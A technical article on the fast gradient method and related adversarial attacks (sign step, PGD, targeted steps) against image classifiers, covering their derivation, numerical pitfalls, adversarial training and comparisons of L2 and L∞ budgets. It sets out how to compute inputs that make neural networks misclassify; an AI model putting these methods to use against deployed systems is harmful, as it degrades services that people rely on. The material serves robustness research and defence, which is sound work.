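# The fast gradient method: normalised-gradient adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

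## Adversarial examples, input gradients and ways of measuring a perturbation

The fast gradient method (FGM) alters an input to a neural network to increase the network's error on it. It moves the input a fixed Euclidean distance in the direction in which the error rises fastest. Researchers use the altered inputs both to attack networks and to train them. The better-known fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from the same direction but shifts every coordinate of the input by the same amount, up or down.

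The fast gradient method and adversarial training both come out of work on adversarial examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that highly accurate image classifiers misclassify images that look almost identical to ones they classify correctly. A second network with a different architecture and different training data often misclassifies the same altered image.

Let x be an input that the classifier labels correctly, with a chosen distance measure and a budget ε > 0. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example: a valid input z within ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. For images, z is valid if every pixel value is between 0 and 1. The difference δ = z − x is the perturbation. Some papers use "adversarial example" more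 loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applies it to anything an attack produces, whether or not the classifier mislabels it.

The definition assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter the correct answer, which is reasonable only for small ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

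### The input gradient

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Its loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how poor those probabilities are for an input x with true class y, given the weights θ. The most common loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier gives the true class. It is zero when p(y) is 1 and grows without limit as p(y) falls towards 0.

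Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights, so it needs the derivatives of J with respect to θ. An attack on a finished network does the reverse. It holds θ fixed and changes x, and for this it needs the input gradient

g = ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y),

a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the input. For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit from the MNIST dataset, g has 784 entries; for a 32 × 32 colour photograph from CIFAR-10 it has 3,072. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that one value increases.

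One forward and one backward pass through the network produce g. The forward pass computes the output of each layer in turn and ends with the probabilities. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, which for cross-entropy is p(y) − 1 for the true class y and p(i) for every other class i. It then multiplies by the derivative of each layer, from the last to the first. The last multiplication, by the derivative of the first layer with respect to its input, gives g. Ordinary training skips this step because it only needs the derivatives with respect to the weights.

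The starting values of the backward pass all approach zero as the network becomes certain of the true class, and g shrinks with them. Croce and Hein show that rounding can then leave exact zeros. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and a gradient attack achieved little until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction. FGM and FGSM both discard the length of g, so a tiny gradient doesn't weaken them, but neither can get a direction from exact zeros.

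### Norms and balls

A norm assigns a size to a perturbation. Three norms matter for gradient attacks, and each has a differently shaped unit ball, which is the set of all perturbations of size at most 1.

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (3, −4) | Unit ball in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the absolute values of the coordinates | 7 | A square standing on one corner, with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) |
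| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared coordinates | 5 | A disc of radius 1 |
| L∞ | Take the largest absolute value | 4 | A square with sides parallel to the axes and corners at (±1, ±1) |

An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, but not how many pixels change. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can use all of it on a single pixel. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which lets the attacker spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it in a few.

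In two dimensions the three shapes do not differ much. The corner of the unit L∞ square is √2, about 1.4, from the centre in Euclidean distance. In d dimensions the corner is √d away, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that shifts each of the 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 therefore has an L∞ size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7. A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known, because attacks with the same ε under different norms differ in strength.

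### The sign step and the linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples with an iterative optimiser, which they had to run separately for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a single formula, the sign step:

δ = ε sign(g).

Here sign(g) replaces each positive entry of g with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, and the perturbation is at a corner of the L∞ ball.

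Along with the formula, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, not because they are too nonlinear, as many researchers had suspected. In a model that computes a weighted sum w·x of n inputs, a perturbation δ changes the sum by w·δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the largest possible increase is εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight, and δ = ε sign(w) achieves it. The L∞ size of this perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows in proportion to n. If the weights of a linear model on CIFAR-10 have an average magnitude of 0.1, shifting each input value by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, can move the sum by about 1.2. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its contributions cancel.

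Modern networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Experiments support the argument fairly well. For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation in the L∞ ball. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The same ε caused a maxout network, a deep network with piecewise linear units, to misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image along the sign direction, the plots of the network's class scores were conspicuously piecewise linear.

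The growth with n comes partly from the choice of norm, because the corners of the L∞ ball move away from the centre as dimensions are added. Under a fixed L2 budget, the best perturbation of the same linear model raises the sum by ε times the L2 norm of w. If all the weights have magnitude m, that is εm√n, so the effect still grows with n, but more slowly. Curvature also limits the argument. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient, and that perturbations align less with the gradient as the budget increases. The linear picture is therefore a better guide to small budgets than to large ones.

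### Stronger attacks, and two kinds of accuracy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. If a step carries the perturbation outside the ball, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed point. For L∞ that means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε. Each step follows the sign of the gradient for L∞ and the gradient divided by its length for L2. Most versions start from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside an L∞ ball of radius 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. To check whether PGD was missing much higher losses, they restarted it 100,000 times around individual images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which led them to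 conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

Croce and Hein later traced several failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It combines four attacks. Two are PGD variants that adjust their step sizes automatically, and the other two are attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients.

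All the gradient attacks above need the network's weights. An attack with such full access is called a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access computes a perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target, hoping that it misleads both.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under a specified attack and budget, and it can vary considerably with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With an L∞ budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the white-box sign step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the seven-step perturbations came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when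 they came from a copy trained only on unmodified images. A robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and for all but one they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

### Adversarial training and its two purposes

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs and recomputing the perturbations against the current weights as training proceeds. Its standard statement is a min-max problem:

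minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples it produces. If the outer problem reaches a very low value, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss much, whatever algorithm an attacker uses.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a neural network. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) replaced it with a single step. They approximated the loss as a linear function around x, found the allowed perturbation that maximised this approximation, and updated the weights on the perturbed input. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes, so they expected training to take about twice as long as usual. PGD approximates the maximum better but adds a forward and a backward pass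 for every step. Single-step training is faster but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

The weight update treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is the true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds strictly for the networks in use, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

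People use adversarial training as a defence, so that a model still answers correctly when someone tampers with its inputs, and as a form of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely and so reduces its error on ordinary test data. Kurakin and colleagues recommend it for both purposes. A defence must show high robust accuracy under strong attacks, while a regulariser must raise clean accuracy, whether or not anyone could carry out the perturbation in practice.

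In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that a language model uses to represent words. A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any actual word, and an attacker who can only type text presumably cannot change the embeddings. The paper therefore proposes the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence against attacks.

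### From the sign step to "fast grad. L2"

The sign step dates from December 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding the scaled gradient itself, which makes it possible to differentiate through the perturbation during training and account for how it will change, but they found this a much weaker regulariser.

L2 budgets appeared the following summer, when Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) limited perturbations by Euclidean length in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their method looks for the direction that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, which requires no label. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) uses the gradient of the ordinary loss and derives a step for each Lp norm, giving the sign step at p = ∞ and the normalised step, ε g/‖g‖₂, at p = 2. In November of that year,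 *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) also set out the L1, L2 and L∞ steps, and Shaham and colleagues described the same three choices. Because several groups described the normalised step within a few months, it makes little sense to credit it to one of them.

The name dates from 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues listed the normalised step as "fast grad. L2" in an appendix comparing single-step attacks and credited Miyato's group with advocating it. The same list includes "fast grad. L∞", which is easy to confuse with the sign step. The L∞ version divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves by the full ε and the others move in proportion to their gradients.

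## How the fast gradient method computes a perturbation

### From a linear approximation to the normalised step

The fast gradient method gives an approximate solution to the inner maximisation of adversarial training, with an L2 budget ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. It relies on the loss being roughly linear close to x:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies the matching coordinates of g and δ and adds up the products. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g·δ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality sets a ceiling:

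g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂.

The product reaches this ceiling only if δ points in the direction of g and has a length of exactly ε. There is one such vector:

δ = ε g/‖g‖₂.

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ turns the gradient into a vector of length 1, and multiplying by ε scales it to length ε, the full budget. The predicted increase in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. The length of the gradient therefore affects the predicted increase, but not how far the input moves.

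Miyato and colleagues write the step with a minus sign, δ = −ε g/‖g‖₂. Their g is the gradient of log p(y), which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so the two formulas give the same perturbation.

### The same derivation for other norms

Lyu and colleagues solve the linear problem for any Lp norm with p above 1. The Lp norm raises the absolute value of each coordinate to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Their solution is

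δ = ε sign(g) (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where the absolute value, the power and the multiplication by sign(g) apply to each coordinate separately.

The best δ uses the whole budget, since otherwise the attacker could lengthen it and increase g·δ. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, g must then be parallel to the gradient of the norm at δ. The entries of that gradient have magnitudes proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1) and the same signs as the entries of δ. Each |δᵢ| must therefore be proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and the budget fixes the constant. Substituting this solution into g·δ gives a predicted gain of ε‖g‖_q, where the Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm.

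The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how evenly the step spreads over the coordinates. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and q is also 2, so the formula reduces to the normalised step. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and every non-zero ratio approaches 1, leaving only the signs, which gives the sign step. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the norm in the denominator approaches the largest absolute entry of g. The ratios for smaller entries are then below 1, so the exponent drives them to zero and the whole budget goes to the steepest coordinate.

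Take an input with four coordinates and the gradient g = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2). With ε = 1, the formula gives these steps:

| Norm that measures the budget | Exponent 1/(p−1) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (limit) | ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| L2 | 1 | (0.85, 0.42, 0.14, −0.28) |
| L4 | 1/3 | (0.87, 0.69, 0.48, −0.61) |
| L∞ (limit) | 0 | (1, 1, 1, −1) |

Each step has size 1 in its own norm, so their Euclidean lengths differ.

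For the L1 case, Lyu and colleagues' printed formula raises the coordinate with the largest derivative by ε, without taking the absolute value or the sign. Code that copies it picks the wrong coordinate when the derivative with the largest magnitude is negative. When several coordinates tie for the largest magnitude, the limit of the general formula divides ε equally among them.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses values of p between 2 and infinity to move gradually from the normalised step to the sign step. When a derivative changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the sign step jumps from −ε to +ε in that coordinate, whereas the step at any finite p changes continuously through zero, as long as at least one other derivative stays nonzero.

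### The algorithm

The method needs a classifier with weights θ, an example x with label y, a budget ε and the range of valid input values, here 0 to 1.

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y).
2. Run the backward pass as far as the input to get g.
3. Square the entries of g, add them up and take the square root to get n = ‖g‖₂.
4. If n is smaller than a tiny constant, use the constant instead.
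5. Set δ = ε g/n.
6. Set x′ = x + δ.
7. Raise any coordinate of x′ below 0 to 0, lower any coordinate above 1 to 1, and return x′.

For the gradient in the table, the squares are 0.36, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.5, so n is about 0.71. Dividing g by n gives (0.85, 0.42, 0.14, −0.28), and with ε = 1 the predicted gain is 0.71. The first coordinate moves six times as far as the third because its derivative is six times as large.

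### Numerical pitfalls

Line 4 prevents a division by zero. The attack library CleverHans does this by setting a minimum for the squared norm. The minimum is 10⁻¹² in the copy of the code kept by IRT SystemX, a French research institute (*Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py*, 2025). A gradient shorter than 10⁻⁶ therefore produces a step shorter than ε. If the gradient's length is 10⁻⁸, for example, the step's length is ε/100. The sign step in the same file has no such minimum and moves every coordinate with a non-zero derivative by the full ε. On a very confident network, the normalised step may therefore look weaker than the sign step for purely numerical reasons.

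The main attack function in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* (2025) makes the minimum more likely to take effect because it averages the loss over a batch, which divides each example's gradient by the batch size. Normalisation usually cancels this division, but in a batch of 100 images, the minimum takes effect when an image's own gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁴. Summing the losses instead would remove this dependence on batch size.

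Mehouachi and Jabari add a small constant to the absolute value of every derivative before normalising. If all the derivatives are far smaller than the constant, the resulting absolute values are nearly equal, so the method takes a step of full length ε along sign(g) rather than a short step along g.

Another mistake is to normalise over a whole batch. Software usually stores a batch's gradients in one array, and a norm function can treat that array as a single long vector. If two images have gradients of length 3 and 4 and ε is 1, the array has length 5, so the images move by 0.6 and 0.8 when each should move by 1. With 100 gradients of equal length, each image would move by only a tenth of ε. *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial by the security researchers at AI Village, avoids the error by flattening each image's gradient into a row, normalising each row and then restoring the shape. The sign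 step avoids it because it treats every coordinate separately.

Clipping to the valid range in line 7 also shortens the step. Let x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), with the same gradient as before and ε = 0.5. The step is (0.42, 0.21, 0.07, −0.14), but the first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 and the last can fall by only 0.1. Clipping leaves (0.10, 0.21, 0.07, −0.10), which has a length of 0.26, and the predicted gain falls from 0.35 to 0.15. The best perturbation for the linear problem within the valid range would use the remaining length to increase the two middle coordinates, giving (0.10, 0.45, 0.15, −0.10) and a predicted gain of 0.23. The library code clips the step without making this adjustment. Clipping reduces the step more for MNIST digits than for most images, because their background pixels are mostly at exactly 0 and cannot go lower. With the sign step, the attacker could not recover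 any of the gain lost to clipping, because each coordinate has its own limit.

Rounding matters if the result has to be saved as an image file. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, restricted all their adversarial images to whole pixel values from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 1 allows a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 on that scale. A coordinate whose derivative is less than about a ninth of the root-mean-square derivative moves by less than half a unit, so rounding returns it to its original value.

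### Curvature and the fixed-point view

Even without these numerical problems, the method uses the gradient at x only, and the gradient changes along the way. A second-order approximation adds a term for this:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so curvature matters more as the budget grows. It changes the size of the gain and also the best direction.

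Suppose that the best perturbation is on the surface of the ball and that the gradient there is not zero. The gradient at x + δ must then point straight outwards, along δ itself. If it pointed to one side, the attacker could slide δ along the surface in that direction and raise the loss. Hence

δ = ε ∇ₓJ(θ, x + δ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, x + δ, y)‖₂.

The unknown δ is on both sides, which makes this a fixed-point equation. Mehouachi and Jabari approach it by iteration, substituting a guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. If the initial guess is δ = 0, the first iterate is ε g/‖g‖₂, which is the fast gradient method's perturbation.

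A small example shows how much later iterates can add. Suppose the input has two coordinates, moving them by a and b changes the loss by 0.8a + 0.6b + 0.2b², and ε is 1. The gradient at the start is (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1, so the method returns (0.80, 0.60). The linear approximation predicts an increase of 1 in the loss, and the actual increase is 1.072. At the new point the gradient is (0.8, 0.84), because the loss is steeper in b there. Normalising it gives the second iterate, (0.69, 0.72), which increases the loss by 1.091. The iterates settle near (0.66, 0.75), where the increase is 1.092. In this mildly curved case, one step achieves about 98% of the maximum increase.

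Mehouachi and Jabari state that the iteration converges if

K = 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂ < 1,

where ‖H‖ measures the strongest curvature. The example has K = 0.8. Roughly, the condition requires that the gradient change by less than half its own length between the centre of the ball and its surface. If the direction of the gradient doesn't change at all between x and the end of the first step, the first iterate is already a fixed point.

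If the loss peaks inside the ball, its gradient at the peak is zero and the right-hand side of the equation is undefined. A fixed point also need not be the global maximum, because a local maximum on the ball's surface satisfies the equation too. To rule out an interior peak, Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex within the ball, meaning that it never curves downwards. They argue that training tends to produce this shape because the Hessian is the sum of a part that never contributes downward curvature and a part that shrinks along with the network's prediction errors. Their plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 training images look convex after ten epochs (passes through the data) but not after one. These plots support the assumption for training images but are weaker evidence for test images, on which the errors are larger.

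### Random starts, repeated steps and chosen targets

An attacker can also compute the gradient at a random point near x. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, draw a starting perturbation uniformly from the L2 ball and compute the gradient there. They add a normalised step of length 1.5ε to the starting perturbation. If the sum is longer than ε, they shrink it to length ε. They then clip the perturbed image to the valid range.

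The longer step recovers part of the gain lost to the random start. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The starting perturbation therefore has length about ε but adds almost nothing to g·δ. After a step of 1.5ε and shrinking back to length ε, the perturbation's component along the gradient is about 83% of ε, compared with about 71% for a step of ε. Under the linear approximation, the random start therefore reduces the gain by about a sixth, but it gives the same image a different perturbation each time it comes up in training.

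A random-start version of the sign step avoids the shrinking by splitting the budget ε in advance. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) describe it in their survey of attacks, *Adversarial Examples*. The attacker first moves every coordinate by α in a random direction, then computes the gradient there and moves every coordinate by ε − α along its sign, so no coordinate moves by more than ε in total. The inventors of this version wanted to attack adversarially trained networks, whose gradient at x can be misleading.

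Repeating the step gives an iterated attack such as PGD. By default, the iterated attack in CleverHans takes ten steps of 0.05 in a ball of radius 0.3, and with the norm set to 2 it takes normalised steps. An iterated attack adds each step to the existing perturbation, whereas the fixed-point iteration discards the old perturbation and starts again from x in the new direction. The difference nearly disappears for very large steps, because shrinking the sum back to length ε then removes nearly all of the earlier perturbation.

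Goodwin and colleagues take K steps of size 2.5ε/K, which together are long enough to cross the whole ball. On two graphics processors, 150 epochs of CIFAR-10 training took 1.2 hours without perturbations, 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven. A momentum version, which CleverHans also includes, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along it, so one unusual gradient has less influence on the direction.

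A targeted attack pushes the network towards a particular wrong class t. The attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and steps downhill:

δ = −ε ∇ₓJ(θ, x, t) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)‖₂.

With cross-entropy, reducing this loss raises the probability of t. Kurakin and colleagues use the sign form of this step and choose as t either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Akhtar and Mian (2018) object in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* that a random class may only make the network confuse two breeds of dog.

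The choice of label matters in untargeted attacks too. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on sign-step images, and it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of images with a sign-step perturbation of 8 out of 255. They attribute this to label leaking, in which a single step computed from the true label changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. For this reason, CleverHans uses the network's own prediction as the label unless the user supplies one. If that prediction is wrong, however, the step lowers the probability of a wrong class and may correct the mistake.

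### Which step a name refers to

Papers and libraries use similar names for different formulas. With ε = 1 and g = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2), the main ones give:

| Name | Formula | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method, or fast grad. L2 | ε g/‖g‖₂ | (0.85, 0.42, 0.14, −0.28) |
| Fast gradient sign method | ε sign(g) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Fast grad. L∞ | ε g/‖g‖∞ | (1, 0.5, 0.17, −0.33) |
| Fast gradient value | c g, with c chosen for each image | c × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2) |

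Rozsa and colleagues introduced fast gradient value, which uses the same direction as the normalised step but has no fixed budget. They move the image along the raw gradient in increasing steps until the network misclassifies it, then search backwards for the shortest distance that still causes the error. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) accordingly describes the method as using a scaled gradient. The survey by Yuan and colleagues gives the perturbation as the unscaled gradient. Following that formula exactly gives a step as long as the gradient, which is almost nothing when the network is confident. The AI Village tutorial starts from a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, then normalises it so that every step has the same length.

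In software, "fast gradient method" often refers to the attack under any norm. CleverHans uses the name because its implementation extends the sign method to other norms, according to its documentation. The user can choose L1, L2 or L∞, and the default is L∞, so an experiment that reports using CleverHans's "fast gradient method" with default settings used the sign step. MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, also lets the user choose the norm under the same name, as shown in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method*.

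*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly omits the sign function from the formula under its heading "Fast Gradient Sign Method", printing x + ε ∇ₓJ. The printed formula adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, which is neither the sign step nor the normalised step.

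## The normalised step and the sign step compared as attacks

### The angle between the two steps

The normalised step and the sign step push each coordinate the same way, up or down, and differ only in how far they push it. The angle φ between them depends on how evenly the coordinates share the gradient. Its cosine is

cos φ = g·sign(g) / (‖g‖₂ ‖sign(g)‖₂) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂),

where d is the number of coordinates. An entry multiplied by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the numerator is ‖g‖₁. The vector sign(g) has d entries of size 1, so its length is √d. For the example gradient g = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2), ‖g‖₁ is 1.2, ‖g‖₂ is 0.71 and the cosine is 0.85, which is an angle of 32°.

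The cosine of the angle between the two steps equals 1 only if all the derivatives have the same magnitude. If the derivatives resemble independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, their average magnitude is √(2/π) times their root-mean-square, so the cosine is about 0.80 and the angle about 37°. As one derivative comes to dominate, the cosine falls towards 1/√d. On CIFAR-10 this limit is 0.018, at which the two steps are almost perpendicular.

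The sign step does not change coordinates whose derivative is exactly zero, so the length of sign(g) is the square root of the number of non-zero derivatives. If the gradient has a single non-zero entry, the two steps are parallel, but the cosine formula with the full d gives 1/√d. Very low cosines occur when the other derivatives are tiny but not zero.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured the cosine between the sign step and the gradient on four ImageNet classifiers during a ten-step sign attack. It averaged between 0.59 and 0.63, an angle of roughly 53°. The coordinates of real image gradients are therefore less even in size than normal draws. The squared ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², one form of the participation ratio, gives an effective number of coordinates, here a little over a third of d. The sign step still keeps much of the gradient's direction,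 since a random direction in the images' 268,203 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient.

### Equal ε and equal size

The Euclidean length of the sign step, ε√d when no derivative is zero, grows with the size of the image:

| Image | d | √d | L2 length of a sign step of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 |
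| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 |
| Colour photograph, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 518 | 16.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in both formulas, the sign step is 55 times as long as the normalised step. The normalised step changes a typical pixel value by about a seventh of one grey level, so rounding to an 8-bit image would erase nearly all of the perturbation.

The example gradient shows what happens to the predicted gain in the loss, g·δ, when the two steps share a length, a largest coordinate or merely a value of ε:

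| What the steps share | Normalised direction | Gain | Sign direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of 1 | (0.85, 0.42, 0.14, −0.28) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.60 |
| L∞ size of 0.5 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.08, −0.17) | 0.42 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.60 |
| ε = 0.5 in both formulas | (0.42, 0.21, 0.07, −0.14) | 0.35 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.60 |

Each step is the stronger attack under its own norm, as the derivation of the steps implies. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) extends this to curved losses by showing that, within its own norm ball of radius ε, each step falls short of the best possible perturbation by an amount that shrinks in proportion to ε². The ranking therefore holds when ε is small, but the lemma does not establish it for larger ε.

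If a CIFAR-10 gradient resembles 3,072 normal draws, the sign step achieves a fifth less gain than the normalised step at equal L2 length, while the normalised step achieves about two thirds less than the sign step at equal L∞ size. The second shortfall is larger because the normalised step's largest entry is usually between 3.5 and 4 times its root-mean-square entry, so scaling the step to keep that entry within the limit makes all the others small.

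No conversion between L2 and L∞ budgets makes the attacks equally strong on every input. For CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, so an ideal attacker with that L2 budget can do at least as much damage. Matching only the predicted gain requires an L2 budget of ε√d cos φ, where ε is the L∞ budget. This L2 budget is 1.39 when the cosine is 0.8, and it changes from image to image with the cosine.

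Human perception does not settle which norm is right either. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists several measures of how visible a perturbation is. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the root-mean-square change. A sign step of 8/255 and a normalised step of length 1.74 on CIFAR-10 both score about 30 decibels, although the normalised step concentrates its change in fewer pixels.

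### An experiment with equal ε

Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient*, tested single-step attacks with and without the sign function. They call the version without the sign "FGM", but it adds ε g, the raw gradient g times a constant ε, without dividing by the gradient's length. They ran both attacks at the same values of ε on the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-18.

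On CIFAR-10, AlexNet classified 63.5% of clean images correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 0% under the sign step and 26.4% under the raw gradient. On MNIST, its accuracy at the same ε was 7.3% under the sign step and 95.2% under the raw gradient. The gap between the attacks was much smaller for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.05, its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 1.9% under the sign step and to 4.0% under the raw gradient, and from ε = 0.1 upwards the two attacks were within half a percentage point of each other.

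The raw step has length ε‖g‖₂, so its size depends on the network and the image as well as on ε. The contrast between the two classifiers probably reflects longer input gradients in ResNet-18 more than any effect of taking the sign. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the raw-gradient noise is invisible, while the sign noise is easy to see. In their pictures, the gradient follows the edges of a digit, while its sign looks like random noise over the whole image. But a sign step of 0.3 changes every pixel by 30% of the full range, and a much smaller perturbation would be harder to see whatever its shape.

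Later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an attack can succeed without the sign. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, cite the same experiments as evidence that the signed gradient is far stronger. Both groups assume that using equal ε makes the comparison fair. To find out which direction damages a network more, an experimenter would have to match the perturbations' sizes in a stated norm.

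### Rescaled gradients inside the L∞ ball

Most of the literature on attacks uses L∞ budgets, under which the sign step is stronger than the normalised step if the linear approximation holds. Several groups nevertheless argue that iterated L∞ attacks would do better without the sign step.

Cheng and colleagues start from the gain of one step, which is ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂ cos φ. A sign step of size α has length α√d and a cosine of about 0.6. A step of the same length along the gradient has a cosine of 1, so it gains more. They therefore replace α sign(g) with

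α√d g/‖g‖₂,

which is a normalised step as long as the sign step, and they clip the accumulated perturbation to the L∞ ball. Steep coordinates may move by more than α in a single step, because an iterated attack does not use its whole budget at once. With ten steps of ε/10, a sign attack cannot bring any coordinate to its limit before the last step.

The direction of steepest increase depends on the norm. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020), which is about training weights, lists ordinary gradient descent as steepest descent under the L2 norm and sign descent as steepest descent under the L∞ norm. Describing the sign as biasing the attack away from the true direction of steepest increase therefore assumes the L2 norm. In an L∞ ball, the sign direction is the steepest one, and the gradient can point away from it.

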